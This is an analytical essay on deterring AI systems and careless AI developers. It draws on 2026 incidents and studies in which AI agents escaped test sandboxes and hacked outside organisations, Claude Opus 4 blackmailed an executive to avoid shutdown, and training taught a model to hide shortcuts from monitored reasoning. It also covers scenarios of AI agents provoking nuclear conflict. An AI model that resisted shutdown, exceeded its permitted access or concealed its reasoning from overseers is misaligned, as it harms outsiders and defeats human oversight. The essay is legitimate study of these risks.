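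Gunitsky argues that the threat of being turned off by humans can deter an AI system only if the system anticipates the punishment and values its own continuity. Some of the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 seem not to have anticipated it. Gunitsky also asks whether a system would value its continuity if it could instantly copy its weights to another server, or if it were a sub-agent designed for some mindless task.

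However, the system may not need a survival instinct to be deterred. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a superintelligence would try to prevent its own shutdown because shutdown would thwart almost any aim it might have. On this view, the system stands to lose further progress toward its goal. For example, a system that aims to prove theorems can't prove any more of them once it is off, whether or not it minds being off.

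This reply to Gunitsky works for a single system with a long-term goal, but not for the cases Gunitsky mentions. A sub-agent that cares only about finishing its current task loses nothing if humans delete it afterward. A system with copies elsewhere, all pursuing the same goal, loses little when humans delete one. To threaten such a system, humans would have to be able to find every copy, and the system would have to believe they could.

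Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) make a broader case against deterrence in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They say deterrence requires an adversary that perceives threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives. In their view, sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect once the AI can replicate, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

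The stronger argument that a misaligned AI system could not be deterred is about power. A system that no longer depends on anything humans control would understand a threat but have no reason to care about it. The argument that it could not be deterred because its incentives differ from human ones is much less convincing. A system that can secure its own energy supply is evidently good at weighing consequences, and it does not need human motives to see that some actions would set it back.

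Generous and colleagues recommend watching for rogue AI, studying it on a machine with no outside connection, and preparing teams and resources in case a system escapes. They also want more secrecy about how defenders detect malicious behaviour, because AI systems train on what people publish about it. These measures are closer to denial than to punishment, because they make it harder for a system to escape or easier to contain one that does.

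Gunitsky prefers a comparison with governments that have to control their own armies. A civilian leader empowers generals who are better at fighting and could stage a coup. Some autocrats respond by promoting loyal officers over competent ones, splitting up the command and restricting the flow of information between units. This makes the army worse at fighting but also less able to overthrow them. Gunitsky likens this to sandboxing, which limits what an AI system can do by confining it to a closed environment.

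The comparison is good, but it still involves deterrence. In the theory Gunitsky draws on, officers obey partly because they calculate that their superiors would detect and punish disobedience. Generals also have careers, families and lives to lose, which gives them the collateral that Gunitsky says an AI lacks. The part about limiting the army's abilities carries over most easily to AI.

### How a threat of shutdown can provoke a first strike

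In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein is more willing to treat an AI system as a party people can bargain with. He confines the argument to systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with humanity's, and the ability to reason about what others will do. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have no more need to bargain with people than people have with ants.

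Goldstein uses a standard model in which two parties contest a pot of resources. War destroys part of the pot and gives the winner the rest. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, each can expect 40% of the original pot from fighting. A peaceful split that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both, which is why most conflicts do not end in war.

The two sides may disagree about their chances, though. If each believes it has a 75% chance of winning, each expects 60% from war, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI, because benchmarks measure AI abilities poorly, nobody has fought such a war before, and many people may assume that AI systems will always be docile.

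Bargains also fail when one side is gaining strength. Suppose humans and an AI system must divide a pot worth 1 in each of two periods. Humans have an 80% chance of winning a war today but expect that to fall to 5% in the second period. A war today would settle who gets the pot in both periods, and war destroys a fifth of the pot in each period. Humans can then expect 0.64 per period from fighting now, or 1.28 in total. If they wait, the system will later demand at least 0.76, its expected gain from fighting then. Even if it let humans have the whole pot today, they would get at most 1.24 in total, so they do better to attack now. A system that can follow this reasoning has a motive to attack first.

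Rendall and colleagues call the same trap a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less secure. Humans could stop a system only before it reached superintelligence, so they would fear waiting too long. The system, in turn, would expect them to try to shut it down. Both sides might have reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

An agreement about the off switch does not easily solve this. Goldstein points out that accepting such an agreement weakens the system, so humans can then demand more from it. If humans instead let the system improve itself, it gets stronger and can demand more from them.

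The danger is greatest when humans threaten a system over its goals rather than its actions. Suppose a government orders the shutdown of every system found to have unintended goals. A system with such goals cannot avert the penalty by behaving well, so in the earlier model *r* is close to 1 once humans find out. The order therefore gives the system a reason to hide its goals or act before humans discover them. A threat against particular acts, such as leaving a sandbox, avoids this problem only if humans would leave a misaligned system running as long as it behaved well. Few developers would want to promise that, and it would be unwise for most of them to do so.

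Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested how models respond to the threat of shutdown. Researchers gave each model control of the email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. Some models also resorted to blackmail in a version where impending replacement was the only motive. The scenario left few other ways to avoid shutdown, so the 96% figure doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But a threat deters only if the target expects to avoid it by behaving well, and nothing in the scenario suggested that the model could.

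### What promises could add

A threat is stronger when its target has more to lose. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein build on this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), which argues that humans and misaligned AIs would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, each doing best by disabling the other. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades over a long period, and whichever side attacked would lose the gains from all future trades.

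In the earlier model, this raises *K*, the value of complying. The system that is roughly equal to its overseers has an expected payoff of 50 from defying them. If trade raises *K* from 20 to 60, the system complies, even though humans are no better at stopping it than before. The rights might also lower *r*, because humans who profit from a system have less reason to shut it down.

One difficulty Goldstein sees in limiting a war between humans and AI systems is that there may be no "AI civilians" to hold hostage, so humans would have nothing comparable to offer in return for the safety of their own civilians. In his illustrative payoffs, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war is therefore worthwhile only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to do the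 same.

To make that more likely, Goldstein suggests publishing "price lists" that match each human city to a cluster of computers, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Either would supply some of the collateral that Gunitsky says is missing.

Under these proposals, property, income and territory give a system something to lose, but they also make it more powerful, which lowers *c*. A system growing stronger may keep its contracts only while it needs to trade with humans. Humans could also repeal the rights, so a system would have reason to doubt the promise. And trade cannot satisfy a system whose goal requires control of nearly everything. Promises seem most useful for the systems Goldstein's argument covers, which have roughly human strength, modest goals and a reason to expect the arrangement to last.

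### How current systems respond to information, prohibitions and penalties

Today's systems are weaker than their overseers in most respects, so the main uncertainty is whether consequences affect their decisions at all. The best evidence comes from a July 2026 cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

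*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the episode in simulation. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the target was a real, unrelated person on the real internet. Mythos 5 then resumed the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access supplied the responses. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the target and the limits of its task.

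After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every run observed, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Neither version contained a penalty, so the replay does not measure deterrence directly. It does show that a model can describe a consequence correctly when asked and still ignore it while working. A model that can foresee a penalty would therefore be deterred only if it also took the penalty into account while working. The prohibition was far more effective than the information, which suggests that Mythos 5 responds more readily to instructions than to facts about who will suffer.

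Other models behaved similarly to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about such harm. Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the target was real. All of them supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

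These failures resemble those of careless builders. A model that never considers the harm is like the founders who never think of the danger, and one that convinces itself the target is fake is like the sincerely optimistic director. A penalty for causing harm would deter such models as little as it deters those builders.

Obstacles had a clearer effect. The researchers tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios where an attack on an outsider was possible but out of bounds. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in between 0% and 8%. When Opus 5 and several other models did not go through with an attack, the main reason was that it would be harmful or out of bounds. In such cases, Mythos 5's reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, so it was easier to stop by denial than by concern for the victim.

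Anthropic's newer models attacked much less, but they also suspected far more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. If the newer models behave well because they think they are being watched, that is a kind of deterrence, and it may last only as long as they think so. They may also simply be better aligned, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which.

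An experiment that did impose penalties had discouraging results. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, recreated a simulated town whose inhabitants, all versions of the Grok model, could steal, intimidate, punch and set fire to buildings. In some runs, the software blocked crimes before they took effect. In others, crimes went ahead, and a proven report led to a sanction.

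Refusal blocked all 341 attempted crimes across 18 runs. Sanctions did not change the behaviour of the agents that received them. In the study where victims could report a crime from anywhere, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed at least 86% of the crimes in every run. Offenders also later targeted the agents that had reported them.

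Other agents showed some signs of responding to the risk of being caught. A signed record of every action proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses, and crime was lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs. This fits research on people, in which a higher risk of getting caught prevents more crime than a harsher penalty does, but five pairs are too few to be conclusive.

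The experiment used one family of models, and the main offender's prompt set it up for conflict. All three researchers helped design the system that did the refusing. Still, Hyland-Wood and colleagues plausibly argue that the sanctions failed because the agents do not fear punishment, may not remember it, and act from a prompt and a profile instead of their own interests. A sanction does not change a prompt that tells an agent to pick fights. A more capable system with lasting memory and goals of its own might respond better to sanctions, but it would be harder to catch.

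### Penalties in training

The penalties that developers constantly apply to AI systems during training work differently from deterrent threats. When a system does something its developers do not want, the training process adjusts its weights so that similar behaviour becomes less likely. The system does not have to expect or fear the penalty for this to happen. Training is supposed to change the system's goals or habits, whereas deterrence leaves its goals alone and gives it a reason not to act on them.

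The distinction is less clear if a system understands that it is in training. It might then avoid the penalised behaviour to keep its goals from changing. In that case the penalty has worked as a threat, and the system could stop holding back when training ends.

Even without any such calculation, a training penalty can change something other than what the developers care about. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start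 of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

The model was penalized for disclosing shortcuts, so it disclosed fewer of them. Training could have produced this pattern by reinforcing whichever answers escaped the penalty, even if the model neither feared punishment nor intended to deceive anyone. Either way, if training has taught a system to leave incriminating parts out of its reasoning, overseers who read that reasoning are less likely to catch misconduct, which weakens any threat to punish it.

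## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the question of who was responsible

In 2026, AI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI attacked outsiders' computer systems, though no human had told them to. The damage was slight compared with what people fear from an unaligned AGI. But the incidents help test whether threats can deter anyone when nobody intends a disaster, because the organisations published detailed accounts that show what people did choose.

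### What people at OpenAI chose

The best-documented case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which models have to find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI meant to confine the agents to a sandbox, but they got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an independent review found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

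The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the technical report OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave one another messages and reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run but advise that the run need not stop. |
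| 5 July | After an outage, staff find unauthorised administrator access to an internal software server. OpenAI takes the server offline and rebuilds it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion that it detected earlier that week and has reported to law enforcement. It does not know which model was involved. |
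| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents' activity. It connects this to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. |

Nobody at OpenAI chose the intrusion, but people there did choose to run a hacking test, with reduced safeguards, on a model they had trained to be persistent. OpenAI (2026) said in its July announcement that it had left protections off to measure the most the models could do. The company already used programs to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since added would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents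 breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software around its public products can make such behaviour over 100 times rarer.

The choice of tasks also mattered. ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something out of bounds.

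The isolation is the strongest point in OpenAI's favour, because the company had tested the sandbox and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody there knew about. The intrusion is still hard to call a blameless accident, because by 7 July, when the tests resumed, OpenAI had already seen agents reach the internet without permission and had found that someone or something had taken over the server on which the isolation partly depended.

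How culpable anyone is depends on who knew what. According to OpenAI, on 27 June the staff on call linked the suspicious activity to agents using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. But the company says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident were unaware of the message board and its significance. Those leaders had blocked the weaknesses they knew of and may have believed the problem was solved. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and a company's employees can collectively know all the relevant facts without any one of them connecting those facts.

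Most of this evidence about human decisions comes from OpenAI itself. The independent review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on six days at OpenAI's premises and was about the models' behaviour. OpenAI says it is still examining how its staff responded to the early signs.

A penalty for breaking into another company would probably have had little effect on the decision to restart the tests, because staff who thought they had closed the gap would not have expected a break-in. A rule against restarting before someone had explained the agents' behaviour would have been harder to ignore, since the staff knew they were restarting the tests.

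### Could it have happened to anyone?

The best argument that nobody was responsible rests on the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 claim that complex technological systems make some accidents inevitable, however well people manage them. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) applies this claim to the break-in and argues that society should even welcome such incidents when they do little damage and are easy to understand, because people can learn from them what to prepare for.

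Perrow's argument fits the escape from the sandbox better than it fits the weeks before. Hidden flaws in software are normal, and no laboratory will find them all. But leaving the monitors off and continuing a run after an alert were ordinary decisions that somebody could have made differently. Even if an accident were unavoidable, there would still be the question of who decided to build and run the system. As the essay acknowledges, Perrow meant to suggest that society might redesign or abandon technologies prone to such failures.

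One could also hold the agents responsible for the attack. One of them reasoned, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. It went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as permission. Others read about the hacking and declined to take part. So at least some agents could recognise that the attack was out of bounds, but no court can fine or imprison an agent.

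### The incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and within a day it found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest dating from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

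Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards it applies to released models. It concedes that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the runs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Neither company knew that the models had internet access, so if either was culpable, it was probably for negligence.

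Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 released harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. It considered whether it was on the real internet and talked itself out of the idea.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

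Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That description is fair for most of what Mythos 5 and the research model did, since they were following instructions under a false belief that Anthropic had given them. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that the belief was false. Anthropic also says it is following a "blameless postmortem" culture, in which engineers study a failure without assigning fault so that people will speak frankly. A prosecutor, by contrast, would ask who was at fault.

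Anthropic's search also shows that punishment has a practical limit, because accidents can go undetected. Nobody knew about the first of these break-ins for about three months, and the victims might never have found out. A builder who expects accidents to go unnoticed has little reason to fear a penalty, even if they take the risk of an accident seriously.

The AISI incident, also in July, again involved Mythos 5, but a government body was running the test. According to AISI, the model tried to get malicious code into an outsider's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI ran the test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Anthropic later called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

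Anthropic had trained the model and AISI had set up the test, so each could point to the other's role. AISI exists to find dangers in AI systems and was not racing to build an AGI, which suggests that removing the profit motive would not prevent this kind of accident. Giving the model better information might not have helped much either, since Mythos 5 kept attacking in the later replay after learning that its target was real.

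### Why computer crime law fits badly

On 3 August, the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the country's main law against hacking. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) compared the break-in to the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer to measure the size of the network. A bug made it spread far faster than he expected, and within hours it had reached some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a Cornell commission concluded that Morris probably did not intend the chaos but had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences. A jury convicted him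 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 1991.

The two cases are only partly comparable because Morris intended the unauthorised entry. He argued that he had not meant to cause damage, and the damage was an accident, but the appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without authorisation. He had written the program to do that. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The company told them to attack targets inside a test.

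*AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's analysis (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), is more optimistic about a prosecution. The Act's main offences require intent or knowledge, but one clause covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could argue that it is reckless to run a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards deliberately turned off and some route to the internet.

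That may well describe recklessness, but the clause applies recklessness only to the damage, and the access still has to be intentional. Someone who fires at a target on a shooting range and hits a passer-by may have been reckless, but did not aim at the passer-by. Cohen and colleagues also cite a case in which a carmaker's remote software update caused unintended damage and a court found that the customer had adequately alleged intent, but there too the company meant to access the cars.

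A prosecutor might instead argue that the agents' intent counts as OpenAI's, much as a company can be held responsible for what its employees do at work. No court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers, but the order does not change what prosecutors have to prove. One commenter on Schneier's post thought that the case looked like recklessness and that the Act had a gap.

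Roughly as the earlier payoff model would predict, a person who sends an AI agent to rob a rival therefore faces a legal threat, while a laboratory whose agent does the same thing by mistake faces little. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to lower a safeguard, including the risk assessment and who approved it, because the record can help defend against a charge of recklessness. But the same record could show that the company knew of the danger. If liability depends on awareness, a company that never assesses the risk leaves less evidence against itself.

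### The lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor is known to have charged OpenAI, Anthropic or any of their staff over the break-ins. The legal response has come through civil suits and state investigations, where plaintiffs do not need to show that anyone intended to break in.

In August 2026, Alabama and other states sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it stop the tests until it could show that it could run them responsibly. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general then announced a subpoena to find out whether poor oversight had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

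In late September a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

California followed on 16 November with a suit alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". California claims that OpenAI knew how it was running the tests, which the company's own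 reports largely confirm. The state does not have to claim that OpenAI knew its agents would attack Hugging Face. Whether the safeguards were legally inadequate is for the court to decide.

According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" and that every major laboratory faces the same problem. This is a weak defence, because a practice can be both common and careless. But it raises a fair question about whether the penalties fall on the least careful companies or on those whose accidents become public.

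OpenAI had announced its main reforms by 26 August, before either lawsuit. It had paused some training, put its largest planned run on hold and required monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning during training and tests that involve tools. The incident seems to have changed the company's view of the risk. The states' demands and the prospect of being sued may also have contributed to the reforms, but the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

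### When an accident looks like an attack

Threats can also go wrong in the opposite way, when a victim mistakes an accident for a deliberate attack and retaliates. Hugging Face made this mistake but did not retaliate. Its 16 July disclosure described an "attacker" and supposed that somebody was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. From a log of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face could reconstruct much of what the agents did, but it could not tell that nobody had ordered the break-in. It responded by repairing its systems and calling the authorities, so the error did no harm, and OpenAI corrected it five days later.

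Between hostile states, such an error could be far more dangerous. Schneier says that if a Chinese company's model had done the same thing, it "would be an international crisis". He doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that the American government would have had to decide whether to believe a Chinese company that said its agents had escaped from a test. OpenAI could support its story by inviting outside investigators and publishing extracts from the agents' reasoning. A Chinese laboratory might not be willing or allowed to do so, and the American government might suspect that the evidence was fake.

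A model's country of origin would not establish who was responsible either. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that an American model attacked an American company, which defended itself with a Chinese model. Hugging Face used that model, GLM-5.2, because the safety filters of commercial models blocked its forensic work. If GLM-5.2 had been the attacker instead, its origin would have shown very little about who was running it, because anyone can download its weights.

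In September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked Australian government servers in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Cory Alpert wrote in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that this raised, for the first time, the prospect of AI systems causing hostile acts "without a political decision behind them". Australia is an American ally, so its government presumably found an innocent explanation easier to accept than a rival government would have.

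During a crisis, a government is more likely to suspect that a break-in was deliberate, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose that in quiet times a country suffers four accidental break-ins by a rival's AI agents for every deliberate one, and that the two kinds look alike. A break-in then has a 20% chance of being deliberate. If a crisis makes deliberate break-ins ten times as frequent while accidents continue at the same rate, the chance rises to 71%. A government that retaliated against every break-in during the crisis would be punishing an accident 29% of the time.

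Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear strategy, describes how this could contribute to a nuclear war. A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party deliberately starts or worsens between two nuclear-armed states. In most writing on the subject, the third party is a smaller state or a terrorist group. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) suggests that it could be an AI agent that earns money to pay for its own computing power and so is hard to shut down.

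In one of Panda's scenarios, such an agent stages a false attack to turn two nuclear powers against each other after they start to regulate computing power it depends on. In another, an agent posing as a trusted independent analyst publishes invented evidence that one side has moved its warheads. These scenarios require an agent with considerable skill and a reason to cause trouble. Panda presents them as possibilities for debate, and thinks AI agents that can support themselves are probably getting closer.

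In another of his scenarios, which assumes much less, a state detects an agent in its systems during a crisis, cannot prove where the agent came from, and concludes under pressure that its adversary controls it. The agent could be looking for the answers to a test, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It does not have to be trying to start a war or have any information about the crisis.

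A reported episode between the United States and China shows how quickly a military might act on false intelligence, though it did not involve a runaway agent. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) retells a CNN report of 18 September about events that spring. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship.

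This account relies on CNN's reporting, which shows that there was a false alarm and that preparations were made to use force. The claim that war nearly followed is Biddle's judgement about what an interception would have led to. A human analyst was using the model throughout, and China had done nothing that anyone could mistake for an attack. The episode is therefore better evidence that officials may trust a machine's mistake than that they would misread a break-in by an AI agent.

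Frequent accidents would also help deliberate attackers. A state that wanted to raid a rival's systems could blame an escaped agent, and each genuine accident would make that excuse more believable. Accepting the excuse too readily would weaken the victim's threats against deliberate attackers, who are the people threats deter best. But if the victim always rejected it, it would eventually retaliate for a break-in that nobody had ordered.

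## Punishing careless development before any harm occurs

If a penalty applies only after a catastrophe, the catastrophe can no longer be prevented, and someone has to work out whether it was an accident. A threat to punish careless conduct applies earlier, for example when a builder skips a required test or launches a system without approval, whether or not harm follows. The builder may not know that its system is dangerous, but it normally knows whether it ran the test.

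### The decision to take care

In the earlier payoff model, a careless builder stood to gain 100 from a working AGI and lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and it put the risk of catastrophe at 1%. Suppose a precaution, such as several months of outside testing, would lower its payoff by 20, and the builder thinks this would cut the risk to 0.5%. Success and catastrophe differ by 1,100, so the reduction in risk is worth 5.5 to the builder, and it skips the testing.

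A penalty of 1,000 after a catastrophe raises the value of care to 10.5, which is still too little. The penalty would have to exceed 2,900 to make the testing worthwhile.

Suppose a regulator detects carelessness with probability *q* and punishes it with a penalty *S*. The expected penalty for skipping care is then *q* × *S*. Care costs 20 and is already worth 5.5 to the builder, so the builder takes care once *q* × *S* exceeds 14.5. If the regulator detects half of all carelessness, any penalty above 29 is enough, a hundredth of what was required when only a catastrophe triggered the penalty.

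| Risk the builder believes in, without and with care | Value of care to the builder | Penalty needed after a catastrophe | Penalty needed for carelessness, if *q* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 5% | 165 | None | None |
| 1% and 0.5% | 5.5 | Above 2,900 | Above 29 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.55 | Above 38,900 | Above 38.9 |
| Zero | 0 | No penalty is large enough | Above 40 |

The penalty needed after a catastrophe grows without limit as the builder becomes more optimistic about its system's safety. But *q* × *S* does not depend on how safe the builder thinks its system is, and it never has to exceed 20, the cost of care. This matters because the most optimistic builder is the most likely to go ahead. The regulator can also collect the penalty before launch, so the threat does not depend on anyone surviving a catastrophe.

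The top row shows the case where the true figures are 20% and 5% and the builder knows them. Taking care then gains the builder eight times what it gives up, so the builder needs no threat of punishment to be careful. A conduct penalty gets a builder with a mistaken estimate to take the same care as if it knew the true figures.

Punishing carelessness before any harm occurs can work even on founders who never think of the danger, as long as they know about the rule. The regulator does not need an exact figure for the risk, but it has to know which precautions are worth taking. Otherwise it may require useless tests, and builders will pay for them.

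### Catching more builders or punishing them harder

Only the product of *q* and *S* matters in this model, so a regulator could detect carelessness half as often and double the penalty without weakening deterrence. Becker (1974) worked out the consequences in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. People offend if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. Catching them requires police and courts, while a fine costs society almost nothing because somebody else receives the money. If offenders care only about the average penalty, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously.

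With a 1% chance of detection, deterring the careless builder would require a penalty above 1,450. A start-up with assets of 200 cannot pay that, and threatening to take more than it has would not deter it further, so the regulator would have to catch it at least 7.25% of the time. Becker also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh, in which case raising *S* lowers *q*.

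The effect of punishment also depends on offenders' attitudes to risk. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of punishment affects crime more than changing its severity. He shows that this would follow if offenders like taking risks. Such people would rather face a 1% chance of losing 1,450 than a 50% chance of losing 29, although the average loss is the same. Founders who bet everything on building AGI may well like taking risks too.

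Later research mostly agrees that raising the chance of punishment deters people better than making the punishment harsher. The criminologist Nagin reaches this conclusion in *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence. In one randomised trial, the threat of a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more in prison for a third serious offence, reduced arrests by about 20% among people with two strikes, compared with similar people who had one, but the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. Three other studies, of longer sentences for gun crime and of the move from juvenile to adult courts, found no convincing deterrent effect.

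Nagin suggests that being caught itself brings the disapproval of friends and family and a loss of social standing, and that these may be far worse than the formal punishment. If inspectors caught an AI company skipping safety tests, it could likewise lose customers and staff before it paid any fine.

Most of this evidence is about street crime, and companies may respond differently. According to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US Justice Department summary of a 2013 essay by Nagin, harsher punishment has so little effect partly because criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes. A large AI company has lawyers who know exactly what the penalties are, so the size of a fine may deter it more than the length of a prison sentence deters a car thief.

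A better reason to prefer a high chance of detection for AGI builders is that someone who is too optimistic about a system's safety may also be too optimistic about getting away with carelessness. If the builder thinks the chance of detection, *q*, is 10% when it is really 50%, it expects a penalty of 29 to cause an average loss of only 2.9 and ignores it. Only a penalty above 145 would work. But the builder can discover its mistake about *q* by watching inspectors catch its rivals, whereas it may get no chance to learn from a mistake about the risk of catastrophe.

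Regular inspections also raise *q* over the life of a project. *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of the race to build advanced AI, includes a chance at each step that an unsafe developer is found out. If that chance is 10% and the project takes ten independent steps, the developer has a 65% chance of being found out before the project is finished.

### Safety rules and liability

Lawyers and economists have long debated when society should make people pay for the harm they cause and when it should tell them in advance what precautions to take. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in a law journal the following year, identifies four considerations:

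- whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk
- whether those who cause harm could pay for it in full
- whether they might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

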